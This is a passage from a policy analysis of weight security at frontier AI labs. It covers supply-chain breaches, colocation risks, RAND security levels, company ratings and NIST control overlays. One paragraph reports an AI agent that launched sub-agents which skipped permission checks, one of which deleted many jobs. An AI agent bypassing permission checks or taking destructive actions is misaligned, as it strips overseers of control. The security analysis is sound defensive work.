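The amount of data stolen is less certain. An extortion gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) identified training methods, not weights, as the main thing at stake for AI developers.

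The stolen information apparently helped with another intrusion. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says the outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview that April gained access on the day it was announced. They used a contractor's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems.

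None of the suppliers in this chain needed a copy of the weights to help outsiders reach the model. An inventory should therefore list suppliers as well as sites, and record what each supplier knows, which credentials it has and which buildings its staff can enter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' catalogue of supply chain attacks is a useful checklist, covering the services and equipment a company uses, vendors with access to its information, outside code in its software, and front companies.

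Deciding where to stop is harder, because every supplier has suppliers. A sensible rule might be to also list the suppliers of any supplier with credentials or physical access, which in Mercor's case could have identified LiteLLM. A single company probably can't trace where its chips and electrical equipment come from. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of IAPS propose that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers.

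### Shared buildings and sites abroad

Site 4 is in a colocation building, where several companies rent racks and share power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of computing capacity. Since a frontier training cluster can fill a whole building, the risk from other tenants probably falls mainly on smaller serving sites and storage.

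Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman worry that a US developer's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors often swap equipment in these shared buildings. A technician or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one. Shared management and cooling systems also offer a digital route in. The article gives no example of anyone stealing weights this way, so it supports checking shared buildings rather than assuming the worst of all of them.

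Checking who else rents space is difficult because landlords rarely advertise it, and with almost no vacancies, a tenant has little bargaining power. Shah and Feldman say that, at a minimum, companies handling frontier systems "should know who their neighbors are." For Larkfield, that means asking the landlord for the names of the other tenants and of the firms that replace parts, along with the rules for entering the room, and asking again whenever the lease is up for renewal. If the landlord refuses, Larkfield can keep the weights elsewhere.

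Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier in other countries because oversight is weaker and US regulators lack jurisdiction. A rule from January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it has effectively been abandoned.

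Distant sites can also face military attack, which locks and firewalls don't prevent. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that in March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages and had nothing to do with theft, but evacuating a damaged building in a hurry could leave drives unguarded. The inventory should therefore record which country each site is in, who could lawfully enter the site and whether anyone could erase the weights remotely.

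### The three-way trust dilemma

When several companies share a site, each can assume another is protecting it. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared AI data centers. Tenants, the customers who use a model there, need their applications and data to stay private. The model's owner needs to protect the weights and algorithms. The operator needs to protect the data center from malicious code and attacks by its own tenants.

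These needs conflict. An operator can find malicious code more easily if it can look inside the programs it hosts, but anyone with that access may also be able to copy the weights. A developer that denies the operator this access has to monitor for malicious code itself.

At site 4, the landlord controls the doors, a contractor replaces broken parts and Larkfield manages the servers. Larkfield might assume the landlord screens technicians, while the landlord assumes Larkfield has encrypted everything a technician could touch. To prevent such misunderstandings, the inventory names one party at each site for each task, such as admitting visitors, screening technicians, updating firmware, holding the encryption keys and destroying old drives. It treats any unassigned task as a gap.

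Confidential computing can reduce how much the parties must trust each other by processing data inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the operator can't read it. Anthropic, working with the security firm Pattern Labs, has described a version for running models in which data is readable only on servers that can be verified as trustworthy. Anthropic presents it as one component of weight security. Using it might change site 4's entry from "yes" to "only if the hardware protection fails", but the site would stay on the list, and a technician there could still destroy a rack of servers.

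### Covering more sites or keeping fewer copies

Once Larkfield knows that seven of its eight sites could expose the weights, it can bring all seven up to a common standard or reduce their number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the seven has an independent 5% chance of a theft a year.

| Larkfield's choice | Sites that could expose the weights | Annual risk at each | Chance of at least one theft |
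|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7 | 5% | 30.2% |
| Improve every site | 7 | 2% | 13.2% |
| Remove four sites | 3 | 5% | 14.3% |
| Do both | 3 | 2% | 5.9% |

Removing four of the seven sites lowers the total risk almost as much as cutting the risk at every site by more than half. Larkfield could move checkpoint storage into the training building, serve foreign users from the main site and destroy failed drives on site instead of sending them to the depot. It could also delete the stray checkpoint and put the machines that need the weights in a weight enclave, a small isolated network that office logins can't reach. That would leave the training building, the main serving site and the management center. Anthropic has already placed strict limits on its development computers, according to ynet.

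Each removal has a drawback. Users abroad wait slightly longer for answers, and some customers may insist on a local site. If the checkpoints are kept beside the cluster, one fire could destroy both, so Larkfield would want a distant backup. An encrypted backup doesn't expose the weights by itself, provided the key is stored elsewhere. The three remaining sites also become more attractive to a thief, so their risk may rise above 5%.

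Covering more sites also has drawbacks. If Larkfield's data supplier had to meet the same requirements as the training cluster, the extra spending would not protect the weights, and assessors would have less time for the management center. Heavy requirements give companies a useful reason to keep fewer copies, but also a reason to claim falsely that a site is isolated. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that the adequacy of such separation is "highly variable". A site should therefore stay on the list until someone has tested its isolation.

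RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes the idea of a few well-protected copies much further for sites that only do inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with strict partitions between their parts and data diodes, which are hardware links that let data travel in only one direction. The parts would communicate through mathematically verified protocols, and each component would have only the few features it needs.

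A facility that answers requests can't block all outgoing data. But if requests come in through one link and answers leave through another, engineers can restrict each link separately, and an intruder can't send weights out through the incoming link.

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It would fit badly with a consumer product that searches the web and is updated every week. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also says that builders could start now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. But the new claim covers only trained models in special buildings, and the next step RAND recommends is detailed design and prototyping. Larkfield could use such a facility for some of the work at sites 3 and 4, but its training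 cluster and checkpoints would be as exposed as before.

### Ideas that aren't in any one place

An inventory of sites works for model weights because they are files. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models, are also in code, messages, documents and people's heads, so a researcher who changes jobs can take a training method with them without entering a data center.

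A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors against insights, six of them new. The new ones involve former employees, people who draw information out of staff in conversation, "shoulder surfing" (reading someone's screen), surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and poisoned training data that makes a model collect or leak secrets. The study drew on 20 experts, and those at its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern. They also judged that even amateurs could carry out some attacks, including using exposed passwords and software supply chain attacks like the one that hit Mercor.

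A stolen training method may be worth more to some thieves than stolen weights. Weights can be used immediately, but they provide only one model. Using a training method requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply it to every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

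A security floor for sites protects some of this know-how, such as code on the training cluster, but not most of it. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At SL2, sensitive research is informally shared only with the teams that need it. SL3 adds formal lists of who may know what, and at SL5 nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. This is a severe restriction because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. RAND therefore allows for different levels of protection, and a developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. However, a thief who gets the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, so protecting the insights partly depends on protecting the weights.

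## Choosing how high to set the floor

Larkfield now has to decide how strong an attacker each site on its list must withstand. SL1 and SL2 are too low for a site that holds frontier weights, since criminal groups and dishonest employees could get past them. That leaves SL3, SL4 and SL5, and each step up takes more money, staff and research time.

### What each level adds

SL3 should stop criminals and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 most of their top-priority operations. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters because each top cyber nation can mount more than 100 of those standard operations a year, and could use one to steal a frontier model from an SL3 site. To steal it from an SL4 site, the state would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it could then not use on another target. SL4 can therefore protect a model even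 from a state able to defeat it, as long as that state would rather use its best people elsewhere.

SL5 would close most of the remaining gap, but nobody has built a training site that meets it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, published an essay with IFP, a US think tank, proposing a national program to reach SL5. Nevo wrote that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them. The program would need two to three years of coordinated work by the White House, the military, intelligence agencies and others. It would include a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale facilities, which the government would own and run with private partners, would cost tens of billions of dollars.

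### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or slightly below SL3. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the rating, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026).

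A single grade for a whole company could describe its typical site or its worst one, which matters more.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema reports. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI had already tightened its security considerably by 2025. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, relayed an earlier Financial Times report that the company kept some computer systems isolated, used fingerprint locks and allowed nothing to connect to the internet without specific approval. OpenAI also limited discussion of a new model to staff on an approved list. If the December rating is right, OpenAI was still at around SL3 with these measures in place.

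Anthropic's own account, in a risk report from August 2026, fits the rating. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, a label from its own scale, not RAND's. They are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

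Despite the similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 treat insiders differently. RAND expects an SL3 site to withstand an employee with inside access. Anthropic originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3, but in May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which may be why the assessors put Anthropic at or just below SL3.

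Anthropic listed ten security measures in the August report but redacted its caveats on six of them, without saying which six. It also gave reasons to expect security to get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which is an example of the weakest-link problem. Attackers are benefiting from better AI models faster than defenders are. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models or copy them through ordinary access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

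One incident in the report suggests that insiders now include software. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions and believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that.

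### What tighter security has cost Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other results, fewer people and programs had standing access to the weights, and the computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default.

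A second effort followed on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give itself time to better protect the weights and improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to security and safety work, and more than 100 others were following.

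Anthropic also built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has begun requiring their use for those models. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, but it suggests that a site could have passed an inspection a year earlier with thousands of flaws that nobody had looked for.

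Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's reasoning that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Those figures allow a rough test of whether such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a theft would wipe out a developer's entire lead over a foreign rival, L, and a delay of length d lowers the chance of theft by Δ. Counting only the lead, the delay pays off if

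Δ × L > d, or Δ > d/L.

To justify a six-week delay, the chance of theft has to fall by at least 23 percentage points if the lead is 26 weeks, or 12 points if it is 52 weeks. That is a large reduction to expect from one round of improvements. But the calculation attributes the whole delay to security, although part of it was for alignment, and it ignores both the protection that the new clusters will give to later models and the harm that a stolen model could do to the public. The required reduction would be larger if the thief lacked enough chips to run the model well, because the thief would then gain less than the full lead.

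The delay looks more serious when measured against other US companies. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a domestic rival, a six-week delay gives up half its lead. If a common floor made every US developer accept a similar delay, they would lose ground only to foreign rivals. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's trading can have many causes.

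### The same level everywhere, or a stricter core

The simplest design sets one level for every site. It is easy to explain, and no one can avoid it by arguing about which category a site belongs in. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes a similarly broad approach, proposing that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company. However, it is hard to find a level that suits every site, because one that lets researchers work comfortably in an office is probably too low for the training cluster.

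A tiered floor sets each site's security level according to what the site holds or can reach. Larkfield might require SL4 at the training cluster, the main serving site and the remote management center, which holds no weights but controls the servers. An office whose staff can only log in to a few approved tools could stay at SL2.

This works only if the separation between the tiers holds. Suppose Larkfield has three core sites with weights and four outer sites without them, and that it can afford one of two plans. An even plan leaves every site with a 5% annual chance of a break-in. A tiered plan cuts this to 2% at the core sites but leaves it at 20% at the outer ones. A break-in at a core site always exposes the weights, while an intruder at an outer site gets through to them with a chance of r. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

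- even plan: 1 − 0.95³ × (1 − 0.05r)⁴
- tiered plan: 1 − 0.98³ × (1 − 0.20r)⁴

| Chance that an intruder at an outer site reaches the weights (r) | Even plan | Tiered plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.2% | 61.4% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| 1% | 14.4% | 6.6% |

The two plans carry the same risk when r is about 15%. The tiered plan cuts the risk by more than half when separation is good, but doubles it when there is none, because Larkfield has left four easy ways in. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that a site should have to pass the same isolation test to qualify for a lower level as it would to leave the inventory.

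### Levels that rise with a model's capability

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks instead require stronger security once a model can do more dangerous things. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
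|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Replace the company's AI researchers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious research into new security methods, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

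In the last two rows, Anthropic recommends more security for the industry than it promises for itself. Its earlier policy committed it to adequate protection whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace. Some of its commitments now apply only when it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. Anthropic resembles the owner in Kunreuther and Heal's model who will invest if the neighbor does, and a binding floor helps most in that case.

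For Anthropic, the right level also depends on who else is bound by the rules. Developers under a credible common regime wouldn't need to guard against theft by one another, so each could plan its defenses around the strongest attackers outside the regime.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a similar trigger. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached a Critical capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach one, even if the model is never released to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes the principle but finds the details vague or missing. At the time of Nevo's essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Companies could therefore require quite different security for the same type of danger.

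Capability thresholds put the heaviest costs where a theft would do the most harm. But a developer can't fully measure a model's capabilities until it has trained the model, and by then the cluster has produced the weights and saved many checkpoints. The cluster therefore has to meet the security level for the model the developer expects, with some margin in case the model turns out more capable.

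Vague wording is a separate weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, and several judged their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The scores measure written commitments, not actual security, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

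Stronger security should not wait for public release, because some of the riskiest models are never released. Anthropic's August report described an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model available to outsiders at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that this model had only ASL-3 protection even though its theft would be extremely bad. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger security, enough to stop SL4-class attackers, for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public one. The proposal would cover research versions without safety training, which a thief could misuse immediately.

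Product names can also be misleading. Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use, and Fable 5, which is public, have the same weights but different filters. Stolen weights would come without the filters, so both models need the same security.

Larkfield can combine capability thresholds with a tiered floor. Each site gets the level required by the most demanding model whose weights it holds or can reach. If R(m) is the level required for model m, and A(s) is the set of models exposed by a breach at site s, the floor for that site is

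F(s) = max R(m), taken over every m in A(s).

Under this rule, one new checkpoint could raise the requirement for Larkfield's whole storage site from SL3 to SL4. Larkfield could avoid that by keeping the new model's checkpoints at the training cluster, which already has to meet SL4.

### The case for building to a high level now

The strongest reason to set a high floor early is that buildings are hard to change. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that the industry could end up with dozens of data centers "that can't be retrofitted for the level of security that's required". Staff can't easily move a building away from a public road or replace thousands of components from an untrusted supplier, though they can change a password rule in an afternoon.

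The choice resembles buying insurance. Suppose a data center costs $2 billion, and the physical protection needed for SL5 would add $200 million during construction. If the building would be worthless without that protection once SL5 became necessary, the extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 is above 10%. If the building would keep half its value because the owner could use it for less sensitive work, the threshold rises to 20%. These figures are illustrative and ignore the time lost building a replacement, which could matter more than the money.

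*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) emphasizes that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the UK government estimates that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, they would double six to nine times during Nevo's two-to-three-year program. A developer that starts construction only after a model proves dangerous would be far too late.

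Nevo answers the cost objection by separating preparing for SL5 from requiring it. The government would pay for the research, pilot sites and tools, and decide later whether anyone has to use them. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its developer expected. Nevo thinks this preparation doesn't in itself slow AI development. This seems to be the most persuasive version of the argument because it limits early spending to the things that take longest.

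Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could act sooner. She told the Financial Times that they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

### The case for a moderate floor

People who prefer a lower floor point first to the effect on research. Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. These measures hinder people who are used to installing new software and sharing results freely. If a high floor slows US developers enough for a rival state to overtake them, they will lose the lead it was meant to protect. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which calls for stronger security, also warns that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inertia, and it suggests that companies ask employees what they could accept.

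Small companies would find a high floor harder to afford. Moving 150 engineers to security was painful for Anthropic, but moving the same number would take three-quarters of the staff at a 200-person company. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Capability thresholds partly do this, since most small companies don't train the most dangerous models. A small company that did train one would need the same protection as a large one, because a theft would do just as much harm. It could rent space at a site that already meets the floor and share the cost with other tenants.

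Companies have good reasons to protect their models, but as the earlier examples showed, those incentives don't cover losses that fall on outsiders. Export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, can make a stolen model harder to use at scale, but they don't keep the weights safe. Supporters of light regulation argue that the incentives and export controls are enough together, a view Arnold describes and rejects.

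A more practical worry is that detailed rules may be wrong. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) warned that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. It recommended that companies adopt rough early versions of their safety practices and revise them often, as they do with products. This approach suits access rules and monitoring software much better than concrete walls, and it works badly if the first serious mistake is the theft of a dangerous model.

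The most fundamental doubt, which some of RAND's experts shared, is whether any company can keep out a determined state. If a state would breach both SL3 and SL4, the money spent on SL4 might do more good elsewhere, perhaps by reducing the number of copies. But this argument applies mainly to SL5-class attackers. SL4 would still stop routine state operations, which are much more numerous, and criminals who use AI tools to attempt what only states could do before.

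A reasonable compromise for now would be to require SL3 at every site from which the weights can be reached, require SL4 at sites that hold the most dangerous models, and design new buildings so they can reach SL5 later. Given the December ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to improve their security to meet even the SL3 requirement.

### Evidence that could change the choice

Realistic test attacks on working sites would be the most useful evidence. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military teams test important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. The case for a higher floor would weaken if teams with SL4-class resources kept failing at well-run SL3 sites, as some of RAND's experts would expect, and would become much stronger if those teams broke into SL3 sites but not SL4 ones.

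A few failed break-in attempts wouldn't prove much. A team that succeeds half the time will still fail four times in a row in about 6% of cases, so a year of quarterly tests at one site could make the site look more secure than it is. One successful break-in is informative straight away, but companies would have to pool results from many sites to learn much from failures.

Anthropic could also measure how much security slows research. It plans to move more of its research into restricted environments, and if it does so in stages, it can compare teams that have moved with similar teams that haven't. Comparing the whole company before and after would be less reliable, because other things are changing too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because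 of help from AI. A speedup that large could make a slowdown caused by security hard to detect.

Engineers could settle much of the dispute about retrofits by surveying existing data centers, which Nevo includes in the proposed feasibility study. If most buildings could be upgraded to SL4 or SL5 at a modest cost, developers could safely wait longer. If most couldn't, each new building not designed to allow such an upgrade would add to the eventual cost.

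Intelligence agencies may know from secret evidence whether a foreign state has already made a particular developer a top-priority target, and Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments. If a developer is such a target, SL4 is too low for the sites that hold its best model, and it would need to move the model to fewer, better-protected sites without waiting for an SL5 building.

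## Writing the requirements for a single site

A security level defines which attackers a site must withstand, but the cloud company running Larkfield's training cluster needs to know what to build, install and forbid. Larkfield's best course is to adapt an ordinary data center standard. Most operators already follow one, but these standards don't cover several features of a training site that matter to a thief.

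### Where ordinary standards fall short

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation examined how well the most widely used security standards, including NIST's main catalogues, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, fit a data center that one company owns and uses only for training. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but several of their assumptions fail inside a training cluster.

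Ordinary standards fail most clearly on inspection. They assume that traffic between groups of machines passes through a firewall or similar device that can examine and block it, as it does in an office network. In a training cluster, the chips exchange results over a dedicated network, the accelerator fabric, which has no such inspection points. Guo and Tomlinson describe fabrics that use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read and write another's memory without involving that machine's operating system. An intruder who controls one server may therefore be able to move data to others without the data passing through any device that could detect the transfer.

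A site could satisfy a rule such as "inspect traffic between network segments" by putting firewalls around the cluster and counting the whole cluster as one segment, which would leave the network that carries the weights unmonitored. Encrypting the data that travels between chips doesn't fix this, because it hides the traffic from the site's own monitors as well as from a thief. The requirements have to focus on things a site can effectively check, such as what code may run on the chips, who may submit jobs and what data may leave.

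The foundation also found that the standards don't treat weights and checkpoints as critical assets, and that the industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as checkpoint tampering. Isolating a cluster after a suspected break-in is also unusually expensive, because its chips sit idle. The foundation recommends using NIST's controls for high-impact systems, with an overlay to adapt them, until a dedicated standard exists.

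### How an overlay works

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, in 20 families such as access control and physical protection. No organization needs all of them, so NIST offers low, moderate and high baselines as starting points. Many controls have blanks for the organization to fill in. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use by filling in blanks, adding guidance and sometimes adding controls, without changing the catalogue's text.

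The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay of this kind. One of its simplest entries, control PE-3(8), covers access control vestibules. A vestibule is a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops an outsider from following an employee inside.

| Part of the control | Content |
|---|---|
| Base text from NIST | Employ access control vestibules at [blank] |
| What goes in the blank | Locations that the organization defines |
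| Value in the SL5 draft | All entry and exit points of Red Zones, the areas where staff may process or store protected information |
| Added guidance | Interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person |

The SL5 value rules out installing one vestibule at the main entrance and keeping an ordinary door at the loading dock, which a site could do if the blank were left open.

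Of the draft's 43 controls, 36 contain blanks. The draft supplies values for 19 of these and leaves the other 17 to each organization, although the guidance often makes the intended answer clear. A common minimum standard needs to fill in more of them. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, already does this in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*, which gives FedRAMP's own values for blanks in the NIST catalogue.

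An overlay also depends on a base set of controls. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, an existing set of high-security requirements. In an outline for one of its AI overlays, NIST (2026) assumes the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. An operator that followed only the overlay could have shielded racks but poor password rules, so Larkfield's contract has to require the base controls as well.

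### The documents available in December 2026

Larkfield can draw on four recent documents. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a framework of 262 controls adapted from the NIST catalogue, is the closest to a ready-made minimum standard. The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that host AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* summarizes it. The other two documents are the SL5 draft and SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's analysis for NIST.

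| Document | Scope | Attackers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 framework | Model weights; 262 controls against 31 attack vectors | Organized criminals and insiders | Research report, August 2026 |
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Weights, research secrets, and the models' inputs and outputs; 43 controls in 10 families | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Version 0.1, March 2026, updated in June |
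| SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson | The computing environment only; threats and basic recommendations, with no list of controls | A wide range, including insiders and state-backed groups | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| ETSI TS 104 033, as described by Help Net Security | Computing platforms in data centers and smaller local facilities | Unauthorized users, other tenants and people attacking a running model | Published specification |

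The number of controls in a standard is a poor guide to its strength. The SL5 draft has only 43 because it covers the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programs. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to do so. The draft's goals are also broader than those of RAND's original levels, because they include preventing sabotage and shutdowns as well as theft.

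RAND designed its SL3 controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. If that timeline is realistic, a developer that started now could meet SL3 by the end of 2027. However, the timeline is a design goal, and no company has yet published a record of meeting it.

None of the four documents sets out requirements for SL4, the level Larkfield wants for its most sensitive sites. RAND's 2024 study lists SL4 measures but doesn't write them as controls with blanks and values. Larkfield would have to start with the SL3 framework, add the study's SL4 measures, and borrow from the SL5 draft where a building or chip would be hard to change later.

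The ETSI specification is most useful for platforms that several customers share, such as a cloud company's serving site. It bans remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, and requires shared chips to keep each customer's work separate. Its requirements fall into six groups, none of which covers buildings or staff vetting: access, data protection, integrity, auditing, incident response and resilience.

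SP 800-239 is background for a future standard. NIST intends to build on its supercomputer overlay, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein observed in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the SP 800-239 draft describes security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes the operator's duties more than those of tenants or model owners. The draft is voluntary, though the firm expects parts of it to be written into contracts.

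Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026, and no later version appears to be public. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, which announced a July workshop, listed buildings, suppliers and staff among the topics, and the workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) included talks on both the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard. In October, NIST and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. These practices concern AI agents that get around an operator's controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so they fill only part of the gap in incident planning that the Foundation for American Innovation identified.

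NIST also has a project to write AI overlays for its catalogue. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* shows that the most visible change since September has been the project's name, which follows an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlay for AI developers, which would matter most to Larkfield, is still only a proposed use case.

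### Limiting what can touch the weights

Thiergart and colleagues would put all of a developer's sensitive work on a private network with no outside connections. This network would contain weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that have to read the weights to train a model, answer requests or study how the model works internally. A researcher outside an enclave could send the model a question and get an answer but couldn't open the file containing the weights. An intruder who took over that researcher's computer would have the same limited access unless the enclave's boundary had a flaw. A cap on outbound data and a ban on spreading one enclave over several buildings would limit the damage from such a flaw.

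An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, whereas antivirus programs try to recognize malicious code and let everything else run. This restriction is meant to stop an intruder from running their own tools next to the weights. It would also have blocked the password-stealing code that hackers planted in LiteLLM, unless someone had approved the infected version.

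The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, a rule researchers will notice more than most because they can't run a line of code on the weights and immediately see the result. To keep research moving, the draft allows code that hasn't had full human review to run elsewhere on the private network, in confined environments with few privileges. That code could include experiments written by AI models.

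The enclave's boundary does little if an intruder can bypass it through the management network. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to give the management network their highest level of protection, isolate it, monitor it where possible and vet firmware suppliers.

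None of the SL5 draft's 43 controls is specifically about management networks, perhaps because isolating one doesn't take years of preparation. Larkfield therefore has to write this requirement itself. It should cover the remote management center as well as the cables inside the training building, since an isolated network still exposes every server if one end is in a badly protected office.

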